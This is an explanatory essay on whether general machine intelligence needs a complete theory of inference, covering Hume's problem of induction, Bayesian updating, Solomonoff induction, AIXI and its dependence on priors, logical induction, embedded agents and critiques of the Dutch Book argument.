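# Can general machine intelligence be built without a complete theory of inference?

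## What is a theory of inference, and why might a machine need one?

Inference is drawing conclusions from evidence or from other beliefs. A theory of inference is a general account of which conclusions evidence supports and how to reach them. A complete theory would cover every kind of reasoning, including the kind that produces hypotheses. Philosophers and mathematicians have worked on such a theory for centuries, but nobody has a complete one. The best-known candidate is Bayesian probability theory, which treats belief as a matter of degree and specifies how degrees of belief should change with new evidence.

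The gap matters to people who want to build machines with general intelligence, meaning the ability to learn and solve problems across most domains that people can handle, including unfamiliar ones. Such a machine would have to reach sensible conclusions in situations its builders never foresaw. Some critics of artificial intelligence (AI) conclude that its builders need the theory first. Others reply that engineers can build a system that learns ways of reasoning nobody has written down.

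### Deduction, induction and abduction

Philosophers usually sort inferences into three kinds, and a wet street will serve for all of them. The computer scientist Erik Larson uses the example for two of the three in an interview, FARSIGHT's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Myth?*

- **Deduction** is drawing what follows necessarily. Rain always wets this street, and it is raining, so the street is wet. If the premises are true, the conclusion cannot be false.
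- **Induction** is generalising from cases. A resident has looked out on fifty rainy days and found the street wet every time, so she expects a wet street the next time it rains.
- **Abduction** is proposing a hypothesis that would explain an observation. She wakes up, sees a wet street and supposes that it rained in the night.

Her abduction could easily be wrong, since a broken fire hydrant would leave the street just as wet. In both abduction and induction, one new fact can undo a reasonable conclusion, which never happens in a valid deduction. Abduction and induction are harder to tell apart from each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), an inductive inference rests only on observed frequencies, while an abductive one appeals, explicitly or implicitly, to what would best explain them. Either kind of inference can lead to the conclusion that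 all elephants are grey.

"Abduction" also has two meanings, and the difference is important for machines. Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who coined the term, used it for a process that, according to The Commens Encyclopedia (2000), includes both generating explanatory hypotheses and selecting some of them for further scrutiny. Most philosophers now use it to mean judging which of the available hypotheses best explains the evidence. The discovery of Neptune illustrates the difference. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, given seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently proposed an eighth. A rule for choosing the best available hypothesis would not have helped an astronomer who hadn't thought of an eighth planet. Such an astronomer would risk choosing what the philosopher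 Bas van Fraassen calls "the best of a bad lot".

### Hume's problem of induction

In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what justifies induction. Bread has nourished people so far, and we expect the next loaf to do the same. That expectation seems to depend on the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. In Henderson's reconstruction of the argument in *The Problem of Induction*, the principle could be supported in only two ways, and both fail. Pure reasoning cannot establish it, because we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature will change tomorrow. Experience cannot either, because any argument from past experience to the future already assumes the principle. So no reasoning from past loaves can justify the expectation about the next one.

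Hume thought people could not stop making such inferences, and he did not conclude that they should. In his view, people who see a flame expect heat out of custom, or habit, which he regarded as an instinct that may serve them better than reasoning would. His answer distinguishes performing an inference well from being able to justify it. If he was right, every successful human reasoner has made such inferences well without being able to justify them.

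### Bayes' rule and a coin

Bayesians approach induction through probability. They express a degree of belief, or credence, as a number between 0 and 1. Before the evidence, each hypothesis H has a prior probability P(H). After evidence E, it has a posterior probability, which Bayes' rule gives:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the probability of the evidence averaged over all hypotheses. A hypothesis gains credence when it makes the evidence more likely than the average hypothesis does.

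Suppose a coin lands heads with a fixed but unknown probability θ. Each value of θ between 0 and 1 is a hypothesis, and a uniform prior spreads credence evenly across them. If n tosses give h heads, the probability of that particular sequence for a given θ is θ^h × (1 − θ)^(n − h). Multiplying this function of θ by the uniform prior leaves it unchanged, and dividing by the area under its curve gives the posterior.

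To predict the next toss, average θ over the posterior. The result is the posterior predictive, the probability of the next observation averaged over all hypotheses weighted by their posteriors:

P(next toss is heads) = ∫ θ^(h+1) (1 − θ)^(n−h) dθ / ∫ θ^h (1 − θ)^(n−h) dθ = (h + 1) / (n + 2)

With three heads in four tosses, the top integral is 1/30 and the bottom one is 1/20, so the probability of heads on the next toss is 20/30, or 4/6. This is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the record and then takes the fraction of heads. The prediction therefore falls between the raw frequency of 3/4 and the prior probability of 1/2. The imaginary tosses soon make little difference. Henderson does the same calculation with white and black balls from an urn and, after 90 white balls in 100 draws, gets 91/102, or about 0.89, which is close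 to the raw frequency of 0.90.

This mathematics goes from past to future, which is the step Hume questioned, but it depends on assumptions. It assumes that the coin's chance stays fixed, that the order of the tosses carries no information, and that the prior is flat. If we replace the one imaginary head and tail with k of each, the rule becomes (h + k) / (n + 2k). With k = 10, three heads in four tosses give a probability of heads of 13/24, about 0.54. The larger k is, the more slowly the reasoner learns. In the limit, she gives all sequences of the same length equal probability and predicts heads with probability 1/2 whatever she sees. She breaks no rule of probability and differs from Laplace only in her prior, so the assumption Hume identified, that nature is uniform, is now in the prior. Henderson concludes that the probabilistic framework may have clarified what Hume's claim means more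 than it has solved the problem.

### Strong and weak Bayesianism

The blogger nostalgebraist (2017) distinguishes two views held by people who call themselves Bayesians. Weak Bayesianism is the view that Bayesian methods are often good tools, with no claim that they define rationality. A statistician who holds this view can use a prior for one problem and a non-Bayesian method for the next. Strong Bayesianism is the view that Bayesian updating is the single ideal of correct inference, which all good reasoning approximates, whether or not the reasoner knows it. The strong view, which nostalgebraist attributes to the physicist E. T. Jaynes and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the one nostalgebraist rejects, while allowing that the weak view may well be true.

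Part of the strong view's appeal comes from arguments that credences which break the rules of probability are self-defeating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the standard case, a Dutch Book. Someone has credence 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation, and will buy bets at matching prices. She pays $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. She has spent $105 and will collect $100 whatever happens. The argument rules out credences that don't fit together, but it gives no reason to prefer starting at 0.75 and 0.25 over starting at 0.01 and 0.99.

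Several readers of nostalgebraist's post called strong Bayesianism a straw man. They said the Bayesian ideal is a standard for judging methods, and that nobody proposes to carry it out literally. A commenter on another critical post, *Against strong bayesianism*, compared it to the Carnot engine, the theoretical limit on the efficiency of heat engines. Writing the Carnot equations on a car's engine does not improve the car, the commenter said, but a good designer knows them. The comparison is partly fair, but it also implies that someone who has the standard may still lack a procedure that a real machine can follow, which is what matters most to a builder.

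### What a complete theory would have to cover

In the coin calculation, the hypotheses are already listed, the prior is chosen, and the arithmetic is easy. A complete theory would have to handle situations where none of this is true.

Bayesians are strongest on updating, but even here their basic rule was too narrow because it requires the reasoner to become certain of her evidence. A gambler who glances at a dark sky and grows more confident that the racecourse will be muddy has learned something without becoming certain of anything. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey generalised the rule to cover such cases.

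The choice of prior is much less settled. Subjective Bayesians permit any prior that obeys the probability rules. Objective Bayesians require more, typically that a reasoner spread her credence evenly unless she has a reason not to. But the resulting prior depends on which quantity she spreads it over, and ignorance alone gives her no reason to choose one quantity over another. A prior that is flat over θ, the coin's chance of heads, gives probability 1/2 to θ being below 1/2, while a prior that is flat over θ², its chance of two heads in a row, gives the same possibility probability 1/4.

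Bayesian updating also doesn't explain where hypotheses come from. Suppose the person tossing the coin secretly swaps it for another after every head. That possibility was not among the values of θ, and no amount of updating will add it. Once somebody thinks of it, Bayesians have proposals for including it. One, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology, keeps the ratio between credences in the old hypotheses, so that 1 : 2 becomes 1 : 2 : x. This doesn't determine x or explain how anyone came to think of the new hypothesis.

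Real reasoners also have limited computation. The probability rules give every logical truth a credence of 1, so an ideal Bayesian never learns anything by working out a consequence. People do learn this way. In 1915 Einstein calculated that his new theory of general relativity implied an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He rightly became more confident in the theory, even though he had no new observations. A theory fit for machines would have to account for that kind of learning and for the computation it requires. As nostalgebraist points out, putting a problem into Bayesian form takes time and memory, and whether to use them is itself a decision.

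Finally, a reasoner that acts as well as observes needs to know what causes what. Someone who sees a wet street should become more confident that it has rained, but someone who wet the street with a hose should not. A table of how often rain and wet streets occur together can't capture this difference, because it would be the same whether rain caused wet streets or wet streets caused rain.

Solomonoff induction is the most ambitious attempt to settle priors and hypotheses together. It gives every possible computer program a prior weight, with shorter programs weighted more, and updates those weights on the data. No computer can run it exactly.

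### The argument from missing theory

These gaps feed a theory-first argument, an argument that general intelligence cannot be built until someone explains the reasoning it requires. The physicist David Deutsch and Larson have each defended a version. Reduced to its skeleton, it runs:

1. General intelligence requires inference of every kind.
2. A machine can do only what its makers can specify.
3. Nobody can specify all of inference.
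4. So nobody can yet build a generally intelligent machine.

The claim that nobody can specify all of inference seems well supported by the list above. The claim that general intelligence requires every kind of inference is acceptable if it means the kinds people use, about as well as people use them, since no human reasons flawlessly. The problem is with the claim about makers and what they can specify.

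An early version of that claim dates from 1843, when Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, took up her objection and suggested a way round it, which was to build a simpler machine that could learn and then educate it, rather than program an adult mind. His suggestion shows that "specify" can mean writing down either the reasoning itself or a process that finds the reasoning.

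The coin example shows the difference on a small scale. One programmer types in Laplace's rule. Another, who has never heard of it, writes a program that tries many values of k in the formula (h + k) / (n + 2k), scores each against records of thousands of past coins, and keeps the value that predicted best. She wrote every line of the program but did not specify the rule it ends up with, and she may be unable to say why that value of k is a good one.

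The argument is persuasive because it switches between two meanings of "specify." If the word means writing down the reasoning itself, the conclusion follows from the premises, but the second programmer's machine is a counterexample to the claim that machines can do only what their makers specify. That claim is hard to deny if "specify" means writing down a process that finds the reasoning, but the argument then needs a different third premise, that nobody can specify a process that would find all of inference. A list of gaps in Bayesian theory does not establish that premise.

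A defender of the argument could reasonably reply that the second programmer supplied both the formula containing k and the scoring method. Her program could never have discovered that somebody was swapping the coins. Perhaps a process that could find every kind of inference would need so much built into it that designing it would amount to having the theory. The main question is then how much its designers must understand about reasoning before a search or learning process can find the rest.

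A sound theory-first argument would show that people cannot build a generally intelligent machine without a complete theory of inference. It would leave open whether such a machine is possible in principle and how soon people could build one, though people sometimes read it as settling those questions too. In the FARSIGHT interview, Larson accepts that such a machine is possible, on the ground that nature has already produced general intelligence, while arguing, without contradiction, that the field's present methods will not get there. The timing depends on more than whether a theory is needed, since a machine that needs none might still be a century away for lack of data or computing power, and one that needs a theory might arrive quickly if somebody finds it next year.

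## How complete is the best Bayesian theory, and can it be run?

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964, is the closest anyone has come to a complete Bayesian theory of prediction. In 2000, Marcus Hutter combined it with a rule for choosing actions to define an agent called AIXI. Both have exact mathematical definitions, so mathematicians can prove what they achieve and whether a computer could run them.

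### Predicting with every program at once

The data arrive as a string of 0s and 1s, and the task is to predict the next bit. The hypotheses are programs for a universal machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation if someone supplies the right program. The programs are strings of bits too. The method has four steps:

1. Take every possible program.
2. Give each program p the weight 2^(−|p|), where |p| is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight.
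3. Run the programs and discard every one whose output contradicts the data so far.
4. Predict by weighted vote. The probability that the next bit is 1 is the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs printing 1 next.

If M(x) is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with the string x, the probability in step 4 is M(x1) / M(x). The weight of program p, 2^(−|p|), is the probability that |p| tosses of a fair coin spell out p, so M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with x when coin tosses supply its program.

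This is Bayes' rule with a very long list of hypotheses. Each program gives the data a probability of either 1 or 0, so updating means dropping the programs that fail and rescaling the weights of the rest. The weighted vote is the posterior predictive. The hypotheses can also involve chance. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe a version that mixes probability distributions, each with a weight that gets smaller as its shortest description gets longer. This list includes from the start the hypothesis that somebody secretly swaps the coin after every head, which updating could never add to Laplace's hypotheses.

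Suppose the data are 1,000 alternating bits, 0101…01. Suppose also that, on a particular machine, the program "print 01 forever" takes 20 bits, while a program that lists the data takes 1,020, with 20 for the instruction "print the following bits" and 1,000 for the bits themselves. Both programs fit the data perfectly, but the looping program has weight 2^(−20), about one in a million, and the listing program has weight 2^(−1020), which is smaller by a factor of 2^1000, or roughly 10^301. The listing program also doesn't help predict the next bit, because adding a 0 or a 1 to the list makes it 1,021 bits long either way, so both versions have the same weight.

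A more serious rival is "print 01 five hundred times, then print 1 forever". It must encode the number 500 and a second instruction, so suppose it takes 45 bits. Its weight is then 2^(−25) times the looping program's, or about one 34-millionth. Such rivals keep the probability that the next bit is 0 slightly below 1, which seems right because patterns sometimes stop.

### The guarantee and its condition

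The same example shows why the method works. Suppose the predictor always guesses the bit with more weight. Each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, because that weight was on the wrong bit. The total weight starts at no more than 1, and the looping program keeps its weight of 2^(−20) because it is always right. So the predictor makes at most 20 mistakes on the alternating string, however long the string is. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) states the general result that, on any deterministic computable sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the length of the shortest program that prints it.

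Meulemans and colleagues give the corresponding theorem for sources that involve chance. With probability one, the predictions converge on the true probabilities, provided that the true source has positive weight in the mixture, a condition known as a grain of truth. The theorem allows the source to change over time as long as some program describes how, so the future need not resemble the past in any simple way.

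So the data source must be computable. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) defend this condition in *From AGI to ASI* by assuming that a computer could in principle simulate any finite physical process. They call this a widely accepted conjecture and name the physicist Roger Penrose as a dissenter, because he has proposed that consciousness may depend on physics no computer can simulate. Hume's problem also remains, because the theorem assumes that one program generates both the past and the future, which is the uniformity he said nobody could justify. The guarantee can also be very weak in practice. If the shortest program for some source is ten billion bits long, the theorem allows about ten billion mistakes.

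### AIXI's rule for choosing actions

AIXI works in the setting of reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. At each step t the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, made up of an observation and a numerical reward rₜ. If the agent's last step is m, the rule, in the form Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, use, is:

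aₜ = arg max[aₜ] Σ[eₜ] max[aₜ₊₁] Σ[eₜ₊₁] … max[aₘ] Σ[eₘ] (rₜ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

The square brackets show which action or percept each operation ranges over. The formula is easiest to read from the right:

- **ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)** is Solomonoff's weighting applied to environments. It is the total of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that produce those percepts when they receive those actions.
- **(rₜ + … + rₘ)** is the reward from now until the last step.
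- **Each Σ** averages over the percepts that might come next.
- **Each max** supposes that the agent will choose the best action at that later step, given what it has seen by then.
- **arg max** picks the present action with the highest resulting total.

The agent takes that one action, receives a percept and does the whole calculation again.

An agent following this rule explores without a separate instruction to do so. For example, suppose the agent has two buttons. Button A always gives a reward of 0.5. Button B gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent's credence that it gives 1 is 0.4. With one press left, A is better because its expected reward is 0.5, compared with 0.4 for B. With ten presses left, pressing A every time earns 5, while trying B first and switching to A if B gives 0 earns an average of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 9 × 0.5 = 6.7. So the agent tries B first.

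AIXI is optimal only on average. Genewein and colleagues explain that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with the universal weights. Another agent may well do better in any particular environment. Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same average into a measure of intelligence, on which AIXI has the top score by definition.

### Why no computer can run it

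Step 3 is the obstacle because no general method can tell whether a program that has printed the first 600 bits correctly and then stopped printing will ever print the rest, as Turing proved in 1936. A computer can only run more programs for longer and add each one's weight when its output matches. The estimate of M(x) then rises towards the true value, but nobody can tell how far below it remains. AIXI is even harder to compute. Meulemans and colleagues note that no program can produce even a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's exact choices, though one can do so for an agent that comes within any chosen margin of AIXI's expected reward.

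The computation required would be prohibitive even without this obstacle. About 10^30 programs are exactly 100 bits long, which is very short for a program. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, say that brute-force approximations need rapidly growing amounts of computation to improve only linearly.

A cleverer construction would not remove the difficulty, because no computable method can meet certain basic demands on inductive reasoning for every computable pattern. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed this in a 1963 argument against the inductive logic of Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formula for how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. An essay published by Glass Bead sets out the demands on such a formula. If a computable regularity is true, the probability the formula gives to the next instance must eventually rise above 1/2. And whatever colour the first eight emeralds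 were, a long enough run of green ones must make it more likely than not that the next is green.

His argument is a diagonal construction. For any computable predictor, he defines a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the one the predictor outputs after seeing the earlier bits. The sequence is computable, because running the predictor is enough to produce it, and the predictor gets every bit wrong.

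We can construct a sequence that Laplace's rule always gets wrong by writing down the opposite of each prediction. Suppose the rule predicts heads whenever (h + 1) / (n + 2) is at least 1/2, and tails otherwise. Before any tosses the probability is 1/2, so it predicts heads and we write down tails. Now the probability is 1/3, so it predicts tails and we write down heads. The next probabilities are 2/4, 2/5 and 3/6, and the rule is wrong each time. The resulting sequence alternates between tails and heads, a pattern that Solomonoff induction learns with at most 20 mistakes. A programmer can easily add a test for alternation, but another sequence will defeat the improved predictor.

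For any predictor that runs on a computer, a program can generate a sequence the predictor always gets wrong, by running the predictor and reversing each bit it predicts. Solomonoff induction avoids this only because it is uncomputable, so no program can run it to find out which bit to reverse. A theory of prediction therefore cannot both cover every computable pattern and run on a computer.

That seriously limits a complete theory, but it limits machines much less. If human brains are computable, each person has a defeating sequence too, and we don't think people lack general intelligence because of it. Constructing the sequence also requires running the predictor at every step. A predictor given enough time can learn every pattern that programs generate within some shorter time limit. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's "speed prior", which favours programs that run quickly as well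 as short ones, restores computability in roughly this way. Genewein and colleagues say that such versions remain impractical.

The best-known working approximation of AIXI, published in 2011 by Joel Veness and colleagues, including Hutter, gives up much more. They replaced the set of all programs with a family of tree-shaped models that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent ones, and gave smaller trees more weight. They replaced the exhaustive look-ahead with Monte Carlo search, which samples possible futures, favoring the promising ones. Without being told the rules, the same agent learned small games including noughts and crosses, a simplified poker, rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, and a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze. This shows that AIXI's outline can guide the design of a real program. But the program can run because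 it leaves out almost every hypothesis that made AIXI universal, and its designers had to choose which ones to keep.

### The choice of universal machine

The looping program was 20 bits long on "some particular machine", and program lengths would differ on another machine. This has a limited effect on prediction. Any universal machine can imitate any other if it first reads an interpreter of some fixed length c, so switching machines changes a program's weight by a factor of at most 2^c. Suppose a machine is contrived so that a one-bit program prints 01 five hundred times and then prints 1 forever. A predictor using that machine will predict a 1 after the first 1,000 bits. When the next bit is 0 instead, it will discard the program and continue predicting.

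An agent may never get such a correction, because what it sees depends on what it does. Leike and Hutter prove that this reassurance does not extend to AIXI, and they construct priors that make AIXI perform badly. Their dogmatic prior starts with any computable policy, such as pressing button A forever. It then gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. While the agent follows the policy, that environment predicts the same percepts as the ordinary mixture, so the agent never gets evidence against it.

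For a small number ε, the weight on the punishing environment stays at 1/(1 + ε). If rewards are scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1, leaving the policy is then worth at most ε/(1 + ε). If ε is 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that leaving the policy would be ruinous, and it will follow the policy as long as it expects the policy to be worth more than 0.01. In a task that rewards correct predictions, such a prior can keep AIXI on a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, which is worse than random guessing.

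A second construction, the indifference prior, uses a machine that scrambles the agent's actions with random bits before passing them to the environment. For an agent with a lifetime of m steps, every policy then looks equally good. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a third example, a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl from acting at all. AIXItl is a computable version of AIXI with limits on time and program length, so making the agent computable doesn't solve the problem.

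These results also undermine the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible. On the Legg–Hutter measure, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, given a suitable choice of machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", dependent on the machine. One could exclude the bad machines as artificial, but nobody has managed to say which machines are natural. Requiring machines to have short interpreters for some reference machine still leaves someone to choose the reference machine.

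Another repair is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp does so, and its average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever machine its prior is based on. To achieve this, it must take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that an agent does well, because an agent can satisfy it by falling into a trap it can't escape and then behaving optimally inside.

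Newer work has added to the family of such agents without settling the choice of prior. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim, 2026) presents the first universal agent that predicts its future rewards directly instead of modelling the environment, and proves that its behaviour eventually becomes close to optimal. The proof assumes a grain of truth, and because it covers only eventual behaviour, it guarantees nothing about a machine's first million decisions. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hutter and Cole Wyeth extend AIXI to goals other than a reward signal and note that objective optimality is hard to prove for agents this general.

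### Consequences nobody has worked out

The classical theory cannot account for the kind of learning Einstein did with Mercury's orbit, because probability theory assumes that an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018, *AGI Safety Literature Review*). Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience.

In Solomonoff induction, the assumption enters at step 3, where the reasoner knows what every program will print. Suppose one program looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and prints a 1 if it finds one. To know whether that program ever prints anything, the reasoner must know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to find out since 1742. No computer could know all these answers, so logical omniscience and uncomputability are closely connected here.

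Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a repair in 2016, called logical induction. They treat credences in mathematical statements as prices in a market, where a ticket pays $1 if the statement is true. By the standard of a Dutch Book argument, nobody should be able to profit with certainty from a reasoner's credences. Logical induction requires only that no trader whose strategy is quick to compute can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If the prices of a statement and its negation kept adding up to $1.05, a simple trader could repeatedly sell both tickets and gain five cents each time. Under logical induction, the prices must therefore eventually stop adding up to $1.05. They may still be wrong for a long time about a statement whose proof is hard to find.

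The authors proved that an algorithm can meet this criterion. If no fast method can predict the digits of π better than chance, the algorithm's credence in each possible digit tends towards 1/10 until it has done the calculation, whereas an ideal Bayesian would have to be certain of the right digit all along. Everitt and colleagues call the model impressive and say it avoids obstacles, related to Gödel's theorems, that arise when an agent reasons about improved versions of itself.

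Logical induction is an advance on the classical theory because a computer can in principle run it. But it runs far too slowly to be useful, and its main guarantees concern the long run, with no practical limit on how long it may take to reach good probabilities. It also covers only what to believe. When Everitt and colleagues surveyed the field, researchers still only hoped for a theory of how to act on such beliefs.

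### An agent outside its own world

AIXI is defined as separate from its environment. It sends out actions and receives percepts, but nothing that happens in the environment can change the way it chooses. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't suppose that the game is simulating her. A real machine, however, is part of the world it reasons about. Its memory can fail, people can rewrite its program, and it may meet copies of itself.

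AIXI cannot represent any of this accurately. Each of its hypotheses can be computed by a program, or at least approximated from below by one, but AIXI itself cannot. So no hypothesis it considers contains AIXI. If its environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment has no weight in its mixture, and the convergence theorem no longer applies. This is misspecification, in which none of the hypotheses a reasoner considers is true.

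The obvious repair is to let the agent predict its own actions and percepts together, as one long string. Wyeth and Hutter analysed this variant, joint AIXI, and found that it can fail even in a very simple world where each percept repeats the agent's last action. For certain uncomputable sequences of actions, it never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will match the action. They also proved that rescaling the predictions so that they add up to 1 solves the problem for deterministic worlds. It is unknown whether rescaling helps in worlds that involve chance, or whether joint AIXI would ever choose those sequences of actions.

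When two agents model each other, each agent's best policy depends on which policies it thinks the other might follow. Adding the first agent's policy to the list of policies the second considers possible changes the second agent's beliefs and may change its best policy, which may then be missing from the first agent's list. The theory needs a set of hypotheses that already contains the agents who reason with it.

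AIXI can include other agents of its own kind among its hypotheses if those hypotheses can use a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to print a given output, even if the program consults the same device. It avoids contradiction by answering at random in borderline cases. Wyeth and Hutter think this method is underrated, partly because there is an algorithm whose answers approach such an oracle's over time. Their main reservation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear what the theory implies about a machine that improves itself.

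Meulemans and colleagues go further and remove the separation between agent and environment altogether. Their agents form hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent itself, so an agent's own choice is evidence about the world. This changes what counts as rational. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. An agent playing against its exact copy can reason that the copy will make the same choice, and so cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a universal predictor can exist that includes itself in its hypotheses, and that such agents can predict one another consistently. These results concern idealised agents, and the proof that such a predictor exists does not make it practical to run.

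### What the theory gives a builder

Many of these repairs address one gap by assuming something a builder doesn't have, usually unlimited computation or time. The one that runs on an ordinary computer, the approximation by Veness and colleagues, depends on its designers choosing a narrow set of hypotheses. The theory does supply a standard for good prediction, with proofs of how well such prediction performs, given a universal machine, a computable source and unlimited computation. People also dispute whether approaching that standard is the same activity as reasoning. *Against strong bayesianism* argues that the ideal Bayesian simulates universes instead of thinking.

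Researchers on Hutter and Legg's side make no larger claim. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, much as the commenter who brought up the Carnot engine did, and say it has not been the main driver of modern AI. They see a possible link to current practice in networks trained to imitate Solomonoff's predictions, but say the argument for it is incomplete.

This supports the theory-first argument's premise that nobody can yet specify all of inference, since even the most ambitious candidate theory depends on choices it cannot justify and calculations nobody can perform. But it also weakens the hope that finding a theory would be enough to build the machine. People have had an exact definition of ideal prediction since 1964, and that definition alone has not been enough for them to build a good predictor that runs.

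## Which criticisms of Bayesianism matter for building machines?

Critics of Bayesianism have other complaints besides uncomputability, and some would apply even with unlimited computing power. Some of these complaints would show that Bayesian updating is not the only correct ideal of inference. Others would show that good reasoners and good statisticians don't work the way the ideal describes, or that the ideal has little to teach about any mind that could exist. People sometimes treat all of them as reasons to think nobody can build general intelligence, but that conclusion requires the further premise that a machine must meet the Bayesian ideal, or a better one, before it can reason roughly as well as people do.

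### The Dutch Book argument

The best-known argument for the Bayesian ideal is the Dutch Book, in which credences that break the rules of probability lead to a guaranteed loss. Suppose a woman has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. If she treats her credences as fair prices, she will pay 60 cents for a $1 bet on each, spending $1.20 to get back exactly $1 whatever the weather.

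A theorem extends this result to every way of breaking the probability rules. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, notes that the argument also needs the converse theorem, that prices obeying the rules never expose anyone to such a loss. Without it, people who obey the rules might be exposed too. Another version of the argument uses bets made at different times, and applies to people who plan to change their credences by some method other than Bayes' rule. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, works through a case in which such a person loses two cents whatever happens. The philosopher Skyrms calls the mathematics of the basic argument rather trivial, and says that what it shows about knowledge remains controversial.

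The controversy is about the steps from betting prices to beliefs. Someone who needs one more dollar for the bus home may sensibly accept a bet at terrible odds, so her prices don't always reveal her credences. The rain example also assumes that two bets together are worth the sum of their separate prices, which *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) calls the Package Principle. Hájek imagines being confident that Labour will win an election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates him betting on politics, so placing a bet on Labour makes a bet on her mood worth less. Anyone who sees a Dutch Book coming can also refuse to bet.

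Even if the woman is guaranteed to lose money, that may not reveal a fault in her beliefs. Hájek takes an example from David Christensen in which a Bayesian Thought Police tortures everyone who breaks the probability rules. People would then have a reason to obey the rules, but not the kind of reason Bayesians are looking for. Christensen's *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (2001) traces the difficulty to the link these arguments make between beliefs and preferences.

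Schwarz's repair is to imagine a second woman with the same credences who cares only about the money from whatever bet is in front of her. She takes the bets and loses. Since nothing is wrong with her goals or her way of deciding, the fault must be in her credences, which the first woman shares. The repair assumes that someone's desires could change completely while her beliefs stayed the same.

People building a machine don't need to settle this dispute. If the argument fails, nobody has shown that a machine's credences must obey the probability rules. Even if it succeeds, it sets a standard that Hájek describes as suitable for logically omniscient agents, not for humans.

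Even recognising a Dutch Book can be too much work for a real reasoner, as a commenter on *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* shows. In the example, there are n statements, each joining three simple claims or their negations with "and". A bet on each statement costs $1 and pays $(n + 1) if the statement is true. A buyer who takes every bet is certain to profit only if at least one of the statements must be true whatever the facts are, and no known general method of checking this stays fast as the list grows.

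People also break the rules of probability in easier cases. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active philosophy graduate called Linda to a group of students. About 85% of them judged it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller, which the rules forbid. Those students presumably had general intelligence, so it doesn't require always following the rules.

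### Rivals to a single ideal

Jaynes made the stronger claim that the rules of probability are the only consistent rules for inference of any kind. He relied on a theorem that the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946. Cox listed requirements that any sensible method of handling uncertainty should meet, and argued that only probability theory meets them.

David Chapman, a writer who used to build AI programs, disputes the conclusions Jaynes drew from Cox's theorem. In *Probability theory does not extend logic*, he writes that Cox's original proof was wrong. Mathematicians have repaired it, but people can reasonably reject some of the theorem's requirements. One is that credence in a statement's negation must vary smoothly, in a technical sense, with credence in the statement. The theorem also represents a credence as a single number, but someone with little information may be willing to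 say only that a probability is between 0.3 and 0.8. Chapman adds that systems designed for such cases have rarely proved useful. His objection therefore weakens the claim that probability is unique much more than the case for using it.

Other standards of good inference exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on formal learning theory describes one that Putnam helped develop, under which a method of learning from observations is judged by whether it will reliably reach correct conclusions.

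The philosopher John Norton denies that a universal schema of induction exists. In his "material theory", inductive inferences get their justification from facts about their subject matter, never from their form. "Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all do" has the same form as "Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all do", but only the first is a good inference. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally share a melting point, while "wax" covers many different mixtures. A Bayesian can reply that such facts belong in the prior. Critics of Norton's theory also ask what justifies our belief in these facts, since the answer seems to require more inductions, which would need more facts.

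If Norton is right, the complete theory of inference that a theory-first argument requires doesn't exist. It then couldn't be a precondition for intelligence, because chemists reason well about bismuth without it. On his view, a machine would still have to learn a great many facts about particular subjects and use them to decide which generalisations to trust.

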